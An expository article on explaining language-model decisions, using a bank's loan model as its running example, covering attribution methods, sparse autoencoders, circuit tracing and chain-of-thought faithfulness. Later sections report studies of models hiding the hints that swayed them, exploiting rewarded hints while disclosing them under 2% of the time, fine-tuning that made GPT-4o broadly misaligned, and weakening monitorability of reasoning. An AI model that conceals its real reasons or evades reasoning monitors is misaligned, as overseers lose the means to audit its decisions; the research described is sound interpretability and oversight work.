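A counterfactual explanation contains no scores. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of an applicant who was refused a loan on an income of £30,000 and would have got it on £45,000. Ideally the explanation describes the smallest change that reverses the outcome, with everything else held constant. If f is the probability of approval and the bank approves at 0.5 or more, the task is to find

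$$\min_{x'}\; d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') \ge 0.5$$

The distance d has to determine, for instance, whether £2,000 less debt is a bigger change than four more months in a job. Wachter and colleagues leave that choice open. They suggest several varied counterfactuals will often help an applicant more than the closest one, especially if the closest involves something the applicant can't change. The EU's Court of Justice has since suggested that this kind of explanation might be enough.

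Software can search the numbers on a form by changing them in small steps. For free text, a typical search replaces one phrase at a time with alternatives that a language model proposes and runs the loan model on each version. It keeps the most promising edits and repeats until the decision flips, then undoes any unnecessary edits. An application with 20 replaceable phrases and five alternatives for each allows 100 single edits but 4,750 pairs, so the search usually has to skip most combinations and may miss the smallest change that flips the decision. It may also find a useless change, such as a rewording that flips the decision without altering any fact about the applicant.

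But a counterfactual is very easy to check. The bank runs the altered application, and either the decision changes or it doesn't.

### What is harder about language models

Tokens often mean little by themselves. A model may process "31,000" as three tokens, "31", a comma and "000", and an applicant learns nothing from a score for the comma. Grouping tokens into words or sentences helps, but the scores then depend on how the tokens are grouped.

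Deleting words can also reverse a text's meaning or create the kind of strange input that Madsen and colleagues' validity condition rules out. For example, deleting "never" from "I have never missed a payment" reverses its meaning, and deleting "missed" leaves a sentence that is barely grammatical. *Towards Transparent AI*, a survey by Palikhe, Yu and colleagues (2025), lists the choice of how to remove features among the main difficulties with SHAP, along with the amount of computation it requires.

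Another complication is that the output may be a long letter. The usual solution is to keep the letter R that the model wrote and measure how changes to the input x affect the probability of writing it again:

$$\log p(R \mid x) = \sum_{i} \log p(r_i \mid x, r_1, \dots, r_{i-1})$$

This also partly deals with random sampling, because the scores explain the letter's probability rather than the random draw. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) compares several methods on fixed responses of this kind from six models. It includes responses built from the most likely tokens and responses built from random draws, but uses only seven prompts.

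### Tracing an answer to the supplied documents

Banks and other organisations often give a language model documents to work from, such as a lending policy and a customer's file. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, developed a method for finding which sentences in those documents led to a particular statement. The software removes a random half or so of the sentences, measures the probability of the original statement, and repeats this with other random selections. It then fits

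$$\log\frac{f(v)}{1-f(v)} \approx b + \sum_i w_i v_i$$

where $v_i$ is 1 if sentence i is present and 0 if not, f(v) is the probability of the statement, and $w_i$ is the sentence's score. The fitting procedure, LASSO, penalises nonzero scores, so most sentences end up with none. Because a statement typically depends on only a few sentences, a small number of runs can be enough. In one example, 32 runs sufficed for a document of 98 sentences.

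The ContextCite paper tested its method on two small models, with up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. With 32 runs per answer, the method matched or beat scores based on attention, gradients, similarity of meaning, or removing one sentence at a time. When a document contained planted malicious instructions, those instructions got the highest score more than 95% of the time.

A sentence with a high score caused the statement but may not support it. Suppose the model misreads "no missed payments since 2019" and writes that the customer misses payments. ContextCite should point to the misread sentence, whereas a search for supporting evidence would find none. If the model relied on something it learned in pretraining, perhaps no sentence will score highly. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) similarly reports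 that removing the selected sentences had a limited effect, since models can write plausible text from memory.

Later methods need less computation or handle longer answers. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) introduces AT2, which uses attention heads, the parallel copies of the self-attention step within each layer. Some heads track the relevant text much better than others, so AT2 learns how much to rely on each one. Learning this took about 64,000 runs of the model, after which attributing a new answer took less than half the time of one run. The results were about as good as those from many ablations per answer. Unlike ContextCite, AT2 requires access to the model's internals, so a bank that only rents its model through an interface can't use it.

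In a long answer, a sentence in the customer's file may affect the conclusion only through an intermediate step the model wrote. CAGE, the method in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025), follows influence through these steps. On two question-answering datasets, it beat direct attribution in all 40 comparisons, by 11% on average.

### Disagreement and instability

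Practitioners have little to guide their choice of method. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, the 24 people who had used feature attribution named 16 different techniques. Of all 34 respondents, 53% said they chose their explanation method partly because it was easy to implement or well documented, and 29% cited rigorous research as a reason.

The choice of method can completely change the explanation. *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) describes a film review in which attention scores pick out "gorgeous" and "seductive", while gradient scores pick out "a" and "movie". Even the same method may give different scores when run twice, as LIME can because it works from a random sample of altered texts. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that users should not overlook this uncertainty.

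Retraining makes instability worse when two features carry similar information, as income and debt-to-income ratio often do. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that in such cases no ranking of features can be faithful to each model, stable under retraining, and free of ties. They found that SHAP rankings were unstable in 68% of 77 public datasets, mostly tables of numbers and categories, when only the random seed changed. Averaging over 25 or more models brought reversals below 1%, but it leaves similar features tied and does not explain the individual model that refused the applicant.

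### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, identified a problem that affects even a single, fixed model. Their theorem applies to complete and linear methods, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over a baseline, such as the training data. It is linear if, when the model adds up separate effects of the features, each feature's score depends only on its own effect.

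A case with one feature shows why this causes trouble. Completeness then forces the score to be

$$\phi = f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)]$$

Two models could both give an applicant earning £31,000 a 12% chance of approval and past applicants an average chance of 30%. Income would score −0.18 in both, but raising it to £33,000 could increase the applicant's chance in one model and reduce it in the other. The score depends only on the model's output at £31,000 and its average over past applicants, so it doesn't show how the output changes just above £31,000.

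The theorem extends this to many features. Suppose a user has to decide from the scores whether a model behaves in one way or another near the applicant. Let specificity be the chance of correctly accepting the first possibility, and sensitivity the chance of correctly rejecting it, each for the least favourable model. Then

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

and tossing a coin does equally well. Two further conditions apply. The type of model must be flexible enough to combine any local behaviour with simple bends elsewhere, as neural networks are, and the baseline must include values outside the range the user cares about. Linear models are exempt.

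This is a worst-case result, and the scores might be more reliable on real models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three image. They used the scores to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every case. LIME and plain gradients sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method was reliable on images.

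None of the eight datasets contained text. The theorem applies to features that can take more than a few values, such as income, so it doesn't rule out predicting what happens when a sentence is present or absent, as ContextCite does. But a bank that used SHAP scores to tell applicants whether to raise or lower a given feature would be making the inference that failed.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model repeatedly on the changes of interest. They estimate that about 20,000 runs would give a better than 90% chance of detecting a model's sensitivity to small changes in ten features together, provided that the output never changes faster than the input. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features, so testing one named fact takes far fewer.

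### Tests on language models

To test an attribution on a language model, researchers commonly keep only the highest-scoring words and see how much of the prediction survives. If s is the model's score for its original answer, the surviving share is

$$\frac{s(\text{kept words}) - s(\text{empty input})}{s(\text{full input}) - s(\text{empty input})}$$

Basu and Chakraborty illustrate this with a positive film review that scores 0.78, against 0.50 for an empty input. With only "gorgeous" and "seductive" left, the score is 0.72, so 79% of the difference remains. If words from other reviews fill the gaps, the score is 0.61 and only 39% remains, even though the attribution is the same.

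They then compared attention and gradient scores with random selections of words, using seven models of up to 8 billion weights and four English tasks. When Llama 3.2 judged whether one sentence followed from another, its attention scores beat random selections 86% of the time if the unselected words were deleted, but only 43% of the time if they were replaced. Its gradient scores beat random selections about 83% of the time in both tests. Switching from deletion to replacement changed the conclusion in five of the 28 comparisons of attention scores.

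With deletion, 18 of 56 combinations of model, task and method did worse than random selection. Sixteen of the 18 were close to chance, winning more than 40% of the time, so the scores were closer to uninformative than to systematically wrong. Basu and Chakraborty also found no detectable correlation between an attribution's performance on this test and its plausibility, measured by its overlap with the words people had marked as reasons.

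Fine-tuning a model on texts with missing words, as one existing test does, would make such texts less unusual for it. But Basu and Chakraborty point out that the result then describes the model after it has adapted to such texts, not the model in use. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) adds that an attribution can score better just because the altered text retains more information, and proposes comparing methods at equal levels of retention.

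The direction of an effect seems particularly hard to recover. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) applied SHAP to 116 internal features of a language model, rather than to input words, and compared the scores with the effects of adjusting each feature. For a simple linear classifier built on these features, the scores correlated at 0.26 with the size of the effects and at about zero with their direction.

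### Which questions can the methods answer?

Attribution methods work best on narrow questions that the bank can check by running the model again. In the two-fact example, removing the missed payments cuts the probability of refusal from 0.9 to 0.3. This result doesn't depend on which attribution method the bank prefers, and an applicant can understand it. The postcode test answers the same kind of question.

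When the input is too long to test every part, an attribution can provide a shortlist of parts to test. An analyst might use ContextCite to narrow a 98-sentence file to three candidate sentences, then remove those three and check whether the model still makes the statement.

Shapley values are useful when facts can substitute for one another. Suppose an application mentions both a bankruptcy and a default, and either would be enough for the model to refuse. Deleting only one doesn't change the prediction, so testing single deletions would wrongly suggest that neither matters. Shapley values divide the credit equally between them, so the analyst knows to try deleting both.

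## What can be read from the model's internal computation?

Editing an application and rerunning the model can show that missed payments led to a refusal, but not how the model got from one to the other. An engineer with access to the weights can record every number the model computes. To turn those numbers into an explanation, the engineer needs units that a person can understand, and evidence that those units affect the output. Researchers have become quite good at finding understandable units, but showing that they affect the output takes further experiments.

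### Why single neurons are hard to read

Besides self-attention, each layer of a transformer contains a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network whose units are called neurons. For each token, a neuron produces one number, its activation. Most neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret a neuron on its own. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons.

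A loan model might have two neurons and three facts to represent. Missed payments produce the activations (1, 0), a new job produces (0, 1), and renting produces (0.7, 0.7). The first neuron is active for both missed payments and renting, so nobody can tell from that neuron alone which fact is present. Even with both neurons, the activations (0.7, 0.7) could come from a renter, or from a homeowner with a few missed payments and a fairly new job. This arrangement works well enough as long as few facts are present at once.

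### Probes

A probe is a simple classifier that reads one chosen fact from a model's internal vectors. A researcher might run the model on several thousand applications, record the vector h at some layer, and label each vector according to whether the applicant rents. Logistic regression then finds a direction w and a constant b for which

$$p(\text{rents}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

fits the labels. Because w can combine many neurons, a probe can often find a fact that no single neuron reveals.

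If the probe works on new applications, the vectors contain information about renting, though the refusal may not depend on it. To test whether it does, the researcher has to change the vector along w and see whether the probability of approval changes. Even then, w may partly track something correlated with renting, such as youth.

A probe also detects only what someone thought to look for. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic argue that finding the right hypothesis will often be harder than testing it, because training can produce mechanisms that nobody expected.

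### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders search for directions without a list of facts to find. An encoder converts the vector h into a long list of feature activations f, and a decoder tries to rebuild h from them:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(h-b_{\text{pre}})+b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}f+b_{\text{pre}}$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. A common version of the training loss is

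$$L = \|h-\hat{h}\|^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i$$

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction and the second penalises activity, so the autoencoder learns to rebuild each vector from a few features. In the two-neuron example, it could rebuild (0.7, 0.7) exactly from the renting feature at strength 1, or from the other two features at 0.7 each. The total activity is 1 with renting and 1.4 with the other two, so the loss is lower for renting. Renting would usually be the correct interpretation, but it would be wrong for the homeowner with a few missed payments and a fairly new job.

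Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that nothing in the loss requires the features to be readable. A person or a language model labels each feature afterwards by looking for what the texts that activate it most have in common. A good label predicts where else the feature will be active, but it may describe something that only occurs alongside what the feature tracks, and then fail on different data.

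Researchers test whether a feature affects the output by removing it (ablation) or by adding a multiple of its direction to the model's vectors (steering).

A common doubt about autoencoders is that training them from different random seeds can produce different features, because many sets of features rebuild the same vectors about equally well. In one experiment in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), editing five features in GPT-2 to make it prefer a different verb form worked on between 3% and 18% of prompts, depending on the seed, though this doesn't show that the features themselves were different. A direction that reliably changes the output when researchers steer with it still has a causal effect, whichever autoencoder found it, so the doubt counts more against the idea that an autoencoder recovers the model's one true list of concepts.

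### From Dallas to Austin

A list of active features doesn't show how one feature led to another. Lindsey and colleagues tried to work this out for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. The model completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have first inferred that the state is Texas, or it might have memorised a similar sentence.

They used attribution graphs, which a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing* by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), describes in detail. They first trained a cross-layer transcoder, which is related to the sparse autoencoder but predicts the MLPs' outputs from their inputs. Its loss, like the autoencoder's, combines reconstruction error with a penalty on activity. The transcoder's 30 million features could then replace Haiku's MLP neurons.

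For a given prompt, the software fixes the attention shares at the values they had in the original model and adds an error term wherever the transcoder's reconstruction is off. The direct influence of an earlier feature s on a later feature t is then a simple product:

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the activation of s, and $w_{s\to t}$ is the strength of the connection. These influences add up to the input to t. The full graph can have millions of connections, so the software prunes it, typically removing about 90% of the nodes and losing about 20% of the explained behaviour. The researchers then labelled the remaining features and grouped similar ones by hand.

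In the graph for this prompt, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and "capital" features activate "say a capital" features. The "Texas" and "say a capital" features both promote "say Austin". "Dallas" also connects directly to "Austin", so a shortcut operates alongside the two-step route.

The graph describes a substitute for Haiku, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it on Haiku itself. Inhibiting the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features, barely affected the "say a capital" features, and made the model name other state capitals. Inhibiting the "say a capital" features made it output something other than a capital. When they suppressed the "Texas" features and activated "California" features found with a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the model uses an intermediate step, "Texas", which appears in neither the prompt nor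 the answer.

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and say that even their published successes capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced the MLPs of an 18-layer model with a transcoder, without correcting the errors, the most likely next token stayed the same in 50% of cases. Individual links in the graphs are more reliable, with a correlation of 0.72 between the estimated influence of one feature on another and the effect of ablating the first. But discrepancies between the whole patterns of effects in the substitute and original models grew considerably from layer to layer.

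Fixing the attention shares prevents the graph from showing why the model attended to one token rather than another. Given three lettered options for the year the Second World War ended, Haiku correctly answers "B". The graph traces this answer to a feature active on tokens after "(B)", but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right year. The same problem could easily arise with a loan model that chooses between A for approve and B for deny, as in the mortgage study.

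### Circuits made of ordinary neurons

Training a transcoder takes a lot of computation and still leaves errors that nobody can interpret. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that ordinary neurons may do just as well. Earlier comparisons had used the MLP's output, in which the contributions of different neurons are already mixed. Arora and colleagues used the neurons' activations before this mixing, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

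Their main test was subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, for example whether the model prefers "are" to "is" after "The parents". Let m be the difference between the two logits. To evaluate a circuit C, they set everything outside it to its average activation and computed

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}$$

where M is the whole model and ∅ is the model with every candidate part ablated. They also ablated the circuit and kept the rest. The same formula, with the rest of the model in place of C, then measures completeness, which should be close to 0 if the circuit contains everything relevant.

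They chose the neurons with relevance patching (RelP), which passes the output score back through a linear approximation of the model. About 200 neurons gave nearly perfect results on both measures, and the circuits were about as small and faithful as those built from sparse autoencoder features. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) cites similar evidence of sparse neuron computation in a larger model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B.

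Arora and colleagues also repeated the Dallas experiment in Llama. They found 257 influential neurons and picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions, which fell into the same six groups as the features in Claude. Steering five of the six groups changed the model's top answer. Adjusting one particular neuron could switch the answer from the capital to the state for most of 50 similar questions.

These results don't refute superposition, because a neuron that has several roles across all text can still have one recognisable role in a given task. They suggest that researchers should compare any new kind of feature with plain neurons before adopting it. Circuits remain hard to read either way. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and they selected the 23 neurons by hand.

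### Several circuits for one behaviour

A circuit can pass these tests without being the only correct description. Suppose a loan model has two parallel routes to "refuse", either of which is enough. A circuit that contains just one of them has a faithfulness of 1. Ablating that circuit leaves the other route intact, so its completeness is also 1, and this high score shows that the circuit omits a route. Lindsey and colleagues found parallel routes for almost every prompt they investigated.

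Completeness is less help when a circuit has the right overall effect but the wrong intermediate steps. Ameisen and colleagues describe a prompt about Copenhagen for which transcoders trained separately on each layer show a chain of seven steps, all involving Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder collapses this chain into features in the first layer. Its graph is easier to read but may misrepresent how the model builds up the signal. Šekrst and Geld make the general point that two mechanisms that always give the same output in tests count as equally faithful in those tests, even if one has parts that correspond to nothing in the model. The Rashomon effect therefore also applies to explanations of a single model.

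More interventions can narrow down the possible circuits, because the same intervention would often affect different circuits differently. Replacing Texas with California ruled out the possibility that the model had only memorised the sentence about Dallas. It was much weaker evidence that the researchers had divided the "Texas" step into the right features.

### Pando, a test with known answers

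For most language models, nobody knows the true mechanism, so it is hard to tell whether an interpretability method has found it. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by fine-tuning a small model, Gemma 2 2B, to follow rules they had chosen. They made 720 models, each trained to follow its own random decision tree. The inputs had ten fields, such as the details of a car for sale, and each tree used between one and four of them to decide "yes" or "no". A third of the models also learned to state the true reasons for their answers, a third learned to state false reasons based on unrelated fields, and a third learned to give no reasons.

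The test was to predict a model's decisions. GPT-5.1 received ten inputs with the model's answers, usually with the output of one interpretability method for those inputs, and wrote a rule. GPT-4.1 then applied the rule to 90 other inputs. The table gives the average percentage of correct predictions.

| Added to the ten examples | No reasons | True reasons | False reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
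| The model's stated reasons | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| RelP | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

The logit lens converts vectors from intermediate layers directly into scores for tokens. Each figure has a margin of error of about two points, so small differences mean little. True reasons were the most useful information, and false reasons were slightly worse than no information. Of the methods that look inside the model, only RelP and gradients consistently helped. Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit.

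RelP and gradients both score the input fields by their influence on the answer, which makes them similar to feature attribution. Zhong and colleagues found that, for the car models, whether a field belonged to the rule accounted for 56% of the variation in RelP's scores and 19% of the variation in gradient scores. For the other methods they analysed, the figure was 2% or less. Nearly half the variation in the logit lens scores depended on which field was being scored, so that method mostly reflected what was in the input, whether or not the rule used it.

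RelP was better at identifying the right fields than at recovering the whole rule. For the models without stated reasons, it raised a score for naming the correct fields from 62 to 78 out of 100. But with four-field trees, every method predicted only 57–61% of decisions correctly, compared with about half for guessing.

A simple baseline program, which searched for decision trees consistent with the ten examples without looking inside the model, scored between 76% and 79%. That is about as good as gradients and better than autoencoders or circuit tracing, although the program had the advantage of being designed for decision trees.

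Circuit tracing may still be useful despite this result. The models were small and the rules artificial. The autoencoders were made for Gemma 2 before this fine-tuning, so they may have lacked suitable features. GPT-5.1 also couldn't run interventions, which provided the best evidence in the Dallas case. But a bank's model would probably be harder to understand than these, and its staff wouldn't have the correct answer to check their explanation against.

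### Comparing a model before and after retraining

Retraining can help researchers by giving them two versions of a model to compare. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI used such a comparison, known as model diffing, to investigate why GPT-4o became broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on bad advice.

They first trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on activity from the middle layer of GPT-4o. They ran the model on the same 44 prompts before and after fine-tuning, and calculated how much each feature's average activation had changed:

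$$\Delta_i = \bar{f}_i^{\,\text{after}}-\bar{f}_i^{\,\text{before}}$$

Wang and colleagues kept the 1,000 features with the largest increases, steered the original model with each one, and narrowed the list to the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. They interpreted these features only after selecting them, by reading the texts that most activated each one.

The strongest of the ten, the "toxic persona" feature, was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Several others responded to sarcasm, including long passages of sarcastic bad advice. The researchers suggest that the model learned to imitate such characters during pretraining. On their account, fine-tuning on wrong answers strengthened this imitation because it makes wrong answers more likely, and the model also began to show the characters' other bad behaviour.

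This understanding came from the analysis, not the retraining. Fine-tuning produced a misaligned model, but neither the car maintenance data nor the falling loss revealed a link to villains in fiction. When only 5% of the fine-tuning examples were wrong, the analysis showed that the toxic persona feature was already noticeably more active, while the behavioural test still measured a misalignment rate of zero.

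Wang and colleagues say that their case was relatively easy because they knew which behaviour they were looking for, had prompts that produced it, and were studying a short, narrow round of fine-tuning. When they ranked features using only the fine-tuning data, without the test prompts, the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still in the top 100. They don't know whether they could then identify which features cause trouble if nobody had noticed the problem. The account is also incomplete, since no single feature reproduced the full pattern of misbehaviour in any of the fine-tuned models.

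Later studies added better controls. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* compares the misaligned model with one fine-tuned on harmless data from the same field, so that changes due to the subject matter cancel out. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* identifies the persona directions before any misaligned model exists, and compares their effects with those of random directions. This is better evidence that the cause existed before fine-tuning.

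This case also partly answers the criticism that simple methods beat sparse autoencoders. Arora and colleagues cite work in which supervised methods, which learn a concept from labelled examples, often do better. But someone has to specify the concept first, and few people would have thought to label sarcasm. Wang and colleagues report that they made faster progress with autoencoders than with simpler techniques, though they base this on experience rather than a controlled comparison.

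### Putting internal activity into words

The newest methods skip the list of features and describe a model's internal vectors in ordinary sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced one at Anthropic in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. It uses two modified copies of the model. The first receives a vector h and writes a description z. The second, R, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the vector. Training minimises the average error:

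$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\|h-R(z)\|^2$$

Gibberish would get a low value on this loss if R could decode it. The researchers therefore start by training both copies on readable summaries, and penalise the first copy for drifting too far from that style. The rebuilt vectors captured 60–80% of the variation in the originals.

The descriptions have helped explain odd behaviour. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to messages in English, and the descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply began. This led the researchers to training examples in which the prompts had been translated into English but the responses had not.

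They also tested whether a description captured something that affected the output. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Opus 4.6 tends to end the next line with "rabbit", and the description at the line break mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, rebuilt a vector from each version, and steered the model with the difference between the two vectors. This changed the rhyme about half the time.

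But the descriptions contain many false details, including quotations that appear nowhere in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend trusting general themes, and claims that recur over several tokens, more than specific statements. Šekrst and Geld raise the more basic objection that rebuilding the vector from a description shows that the description has enough information to identify it, as a shelf number does for a book, but not that the description is true. They accept that steering shows the vector affects the output, but argue that this doesn't settle whether the vector represents, for example, a belief or just an instruction in the prompt.

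More training doesn't reliably reduce false claims in the descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, while *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) found that unsupported details increased even as the descriptions became more useful. That study limited the increase by training on the range of vectors that fit a description rather than on a single vector. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, made descriptions more accurate by briefly rewarding true claims at the end of training. All their measures improved during the first 100 rounds of training, but some later declined even as reconstruction kept improving. For example, the descriptions became less likely to mention a plausible technique for solving a maths problem.

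These descriptions seem better suited to finding out what fine-tuning did than to explaining individual decisions. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) could identify the purpose of a model's fine-tuning before the model had written any tokens (*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*), though the best existing methods were better at detecting emergent misalignment. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested three tools that read internal activity, including natural language autoencoders, and found them no better than the transcript alone for predicting which prompt edits would change a model's behaviour. When an edit did change the behaviour, the descriptions explicitly identified the cause only 0.6% of the time.

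## Can a model explain itself, and does training make its account more accurate?

A bank that only rents its loan model can't inspect the model's internal features, but it can ask the model for its reasons. The reply may name the wrong cause, as in the postcode example. Researchers can train a model on the results of tests like the postcode one, which makes its explanations much more accurate on questions like those in the training data but improves them less reliably on other questions.

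### Reasons before and after the answer

Many models now write out intermediate steps before they answer, which researchers call written reasoning or chain of thought. Each new token depends on all the text before it, so these steps may influence the answer. For example, if a model writes "debts are 38% of income, which is high" and then "refuse", the remark about debts was part of the input to the decision. A model asked to explain an answer it has already given may write the same remark, but that remark can't have influenced the answer.

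However, a model's written reasoning doesn't always influence its answer. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut Claude models' reasoning short or added mistakes to it, and the effect on the answer varied substantially between tasks (reported in Young, 2026, *Lie to Me*). *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites newer evidence that models can keep writing long after their answer is fixed.

Ordinary retraining does little to make written reasoning faithful. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) describes an early method called STaR. A model generates reasoning for many questions and is then fine-tuned on the reasoning that ended in a correct answer, which makes similar reasoning more likely. Newer models are trained by reinforcement learning on a much larger scale, but the reward still depends largely on the final answer. Reasoning that omits the real cause of a correct answer therefore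 gets as much reward as reasoning that discloses it.

### Planting a cue

To test whether reasoning is faithful, researchers need to know at least one real cause of an answer, and the easiest way to know one is to plant it. They take a multiple-choice question that a model answers with A and add a hint, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B". If the model now answers B, the hint probably caused the change. They then check whether the reasoning mentions the hint, and compute

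$$\text{disclosure rate} = \frac{\text{changed answers whose reasoning mentions the hint}}{\text{all answers changed by the hint}}$$

According to Young, Turpin and colleagues found in 2023 that suggested answers and patterns in the example questions swayed models without appearing in their reasoning. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two models trained to reason at length. When a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so a long explanation may still omit what changed the answer.

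Chen and colleagues also found that further reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers, raised the disclosure rate modestly before it levelled off. When using hints earned reward, reinforcement learning made a model use them more often, but its stated reasoning mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models with 498 questions, asking each question once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint. Among the 10,276 answers that changed, the disclosure rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Training method and model family predicted the rate better than size did. A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers, so an applicant who sees only the final answer would miss most of them.

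These figures depend partly on whether a passing mention counts as disclosure. Three ways of classifying Young's 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Disclosure rates also vary with the kind of hint. Young cites a test by Cornish and Rogers on 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 disclosed 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

The test may also be becoming less useful. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) points out that planted hints change capable models' answers less and less often, which leaves few changed answers to examine. And a model that disclosed every planted hint could still omit the ordinary facts behind its decision on a loan application.

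### What imperfect reasoning is good for

Suppose a loan model's reasoning mentions the postcode in only 40% of the refusals that the postcode caused. The reasoning is then a poor explanation of any single refusal. But if the omissions are random, an auditor who reads the reasoning for ten such refusals has a 99.4% chance (1 − 0.6¹⁰) of seeing the postcode mentioned at least once, which would reveal the problem. The auditor would be much less likely to discover it if the model consistently left out the postcode.

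OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that monitoring a model's written reasoning for misbehaviour can be far more effective than monitoring its actions and outputs alone. The company's researchers worry that changes in training may eliminate this advantage.

Two 2025 studies cited in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, by Emmons and colleagues and by Von Arx, found that written reasoning also tends to be more faithful when the model can't do the task without it. This makes sense for a long calculation, where later tokens can build on the intermediate results the model has written down. If those results were wrong, the model would usually get the wrong answer.

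This doesn't help the refused applicant much, because a model can choose between "approve" and "refuse" in a single token, as in the mortgage study, and so probably doesn't need written reasoning for most loan decisions. Fewer tasks now require it, too. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote no working when it solved maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The previous best was on problems that would take about 6 minutes.

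### Can a reader predict the model from its explanation?

Mayne and colleagues avoid planted hints by asking whether an explanation helps a reader predict what the model will do in similar cases. They turned seven datasets into yes-or-no questions, such as whether a person in census data earns more than $50,000 a year or how someone responded to a bank's marketing campaign. Eighteen models answered the questions and explained their answers. Five models acting as readers then guessed how each of the 18 would answer a similar question, which in most of the datasets differed in at most two facts. They guessed once with the explanation and once without it. If A is the share of correct guesses, the score is

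$$\text{gain} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

An explanation that raises A from 70% to 79% removes 9 of the 30 points of error, a gain of 30%.

Explanations from all 18 models helped readers guess better on average, with gains between 11% and 37%. The average gain was 43% for a diabetes dataset but only 6% for moral dilemmas. Between 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five readers to the wrong guess. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 could continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It continued straight, explaining that it followed the principle of not taking active measures when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve and kill the men.

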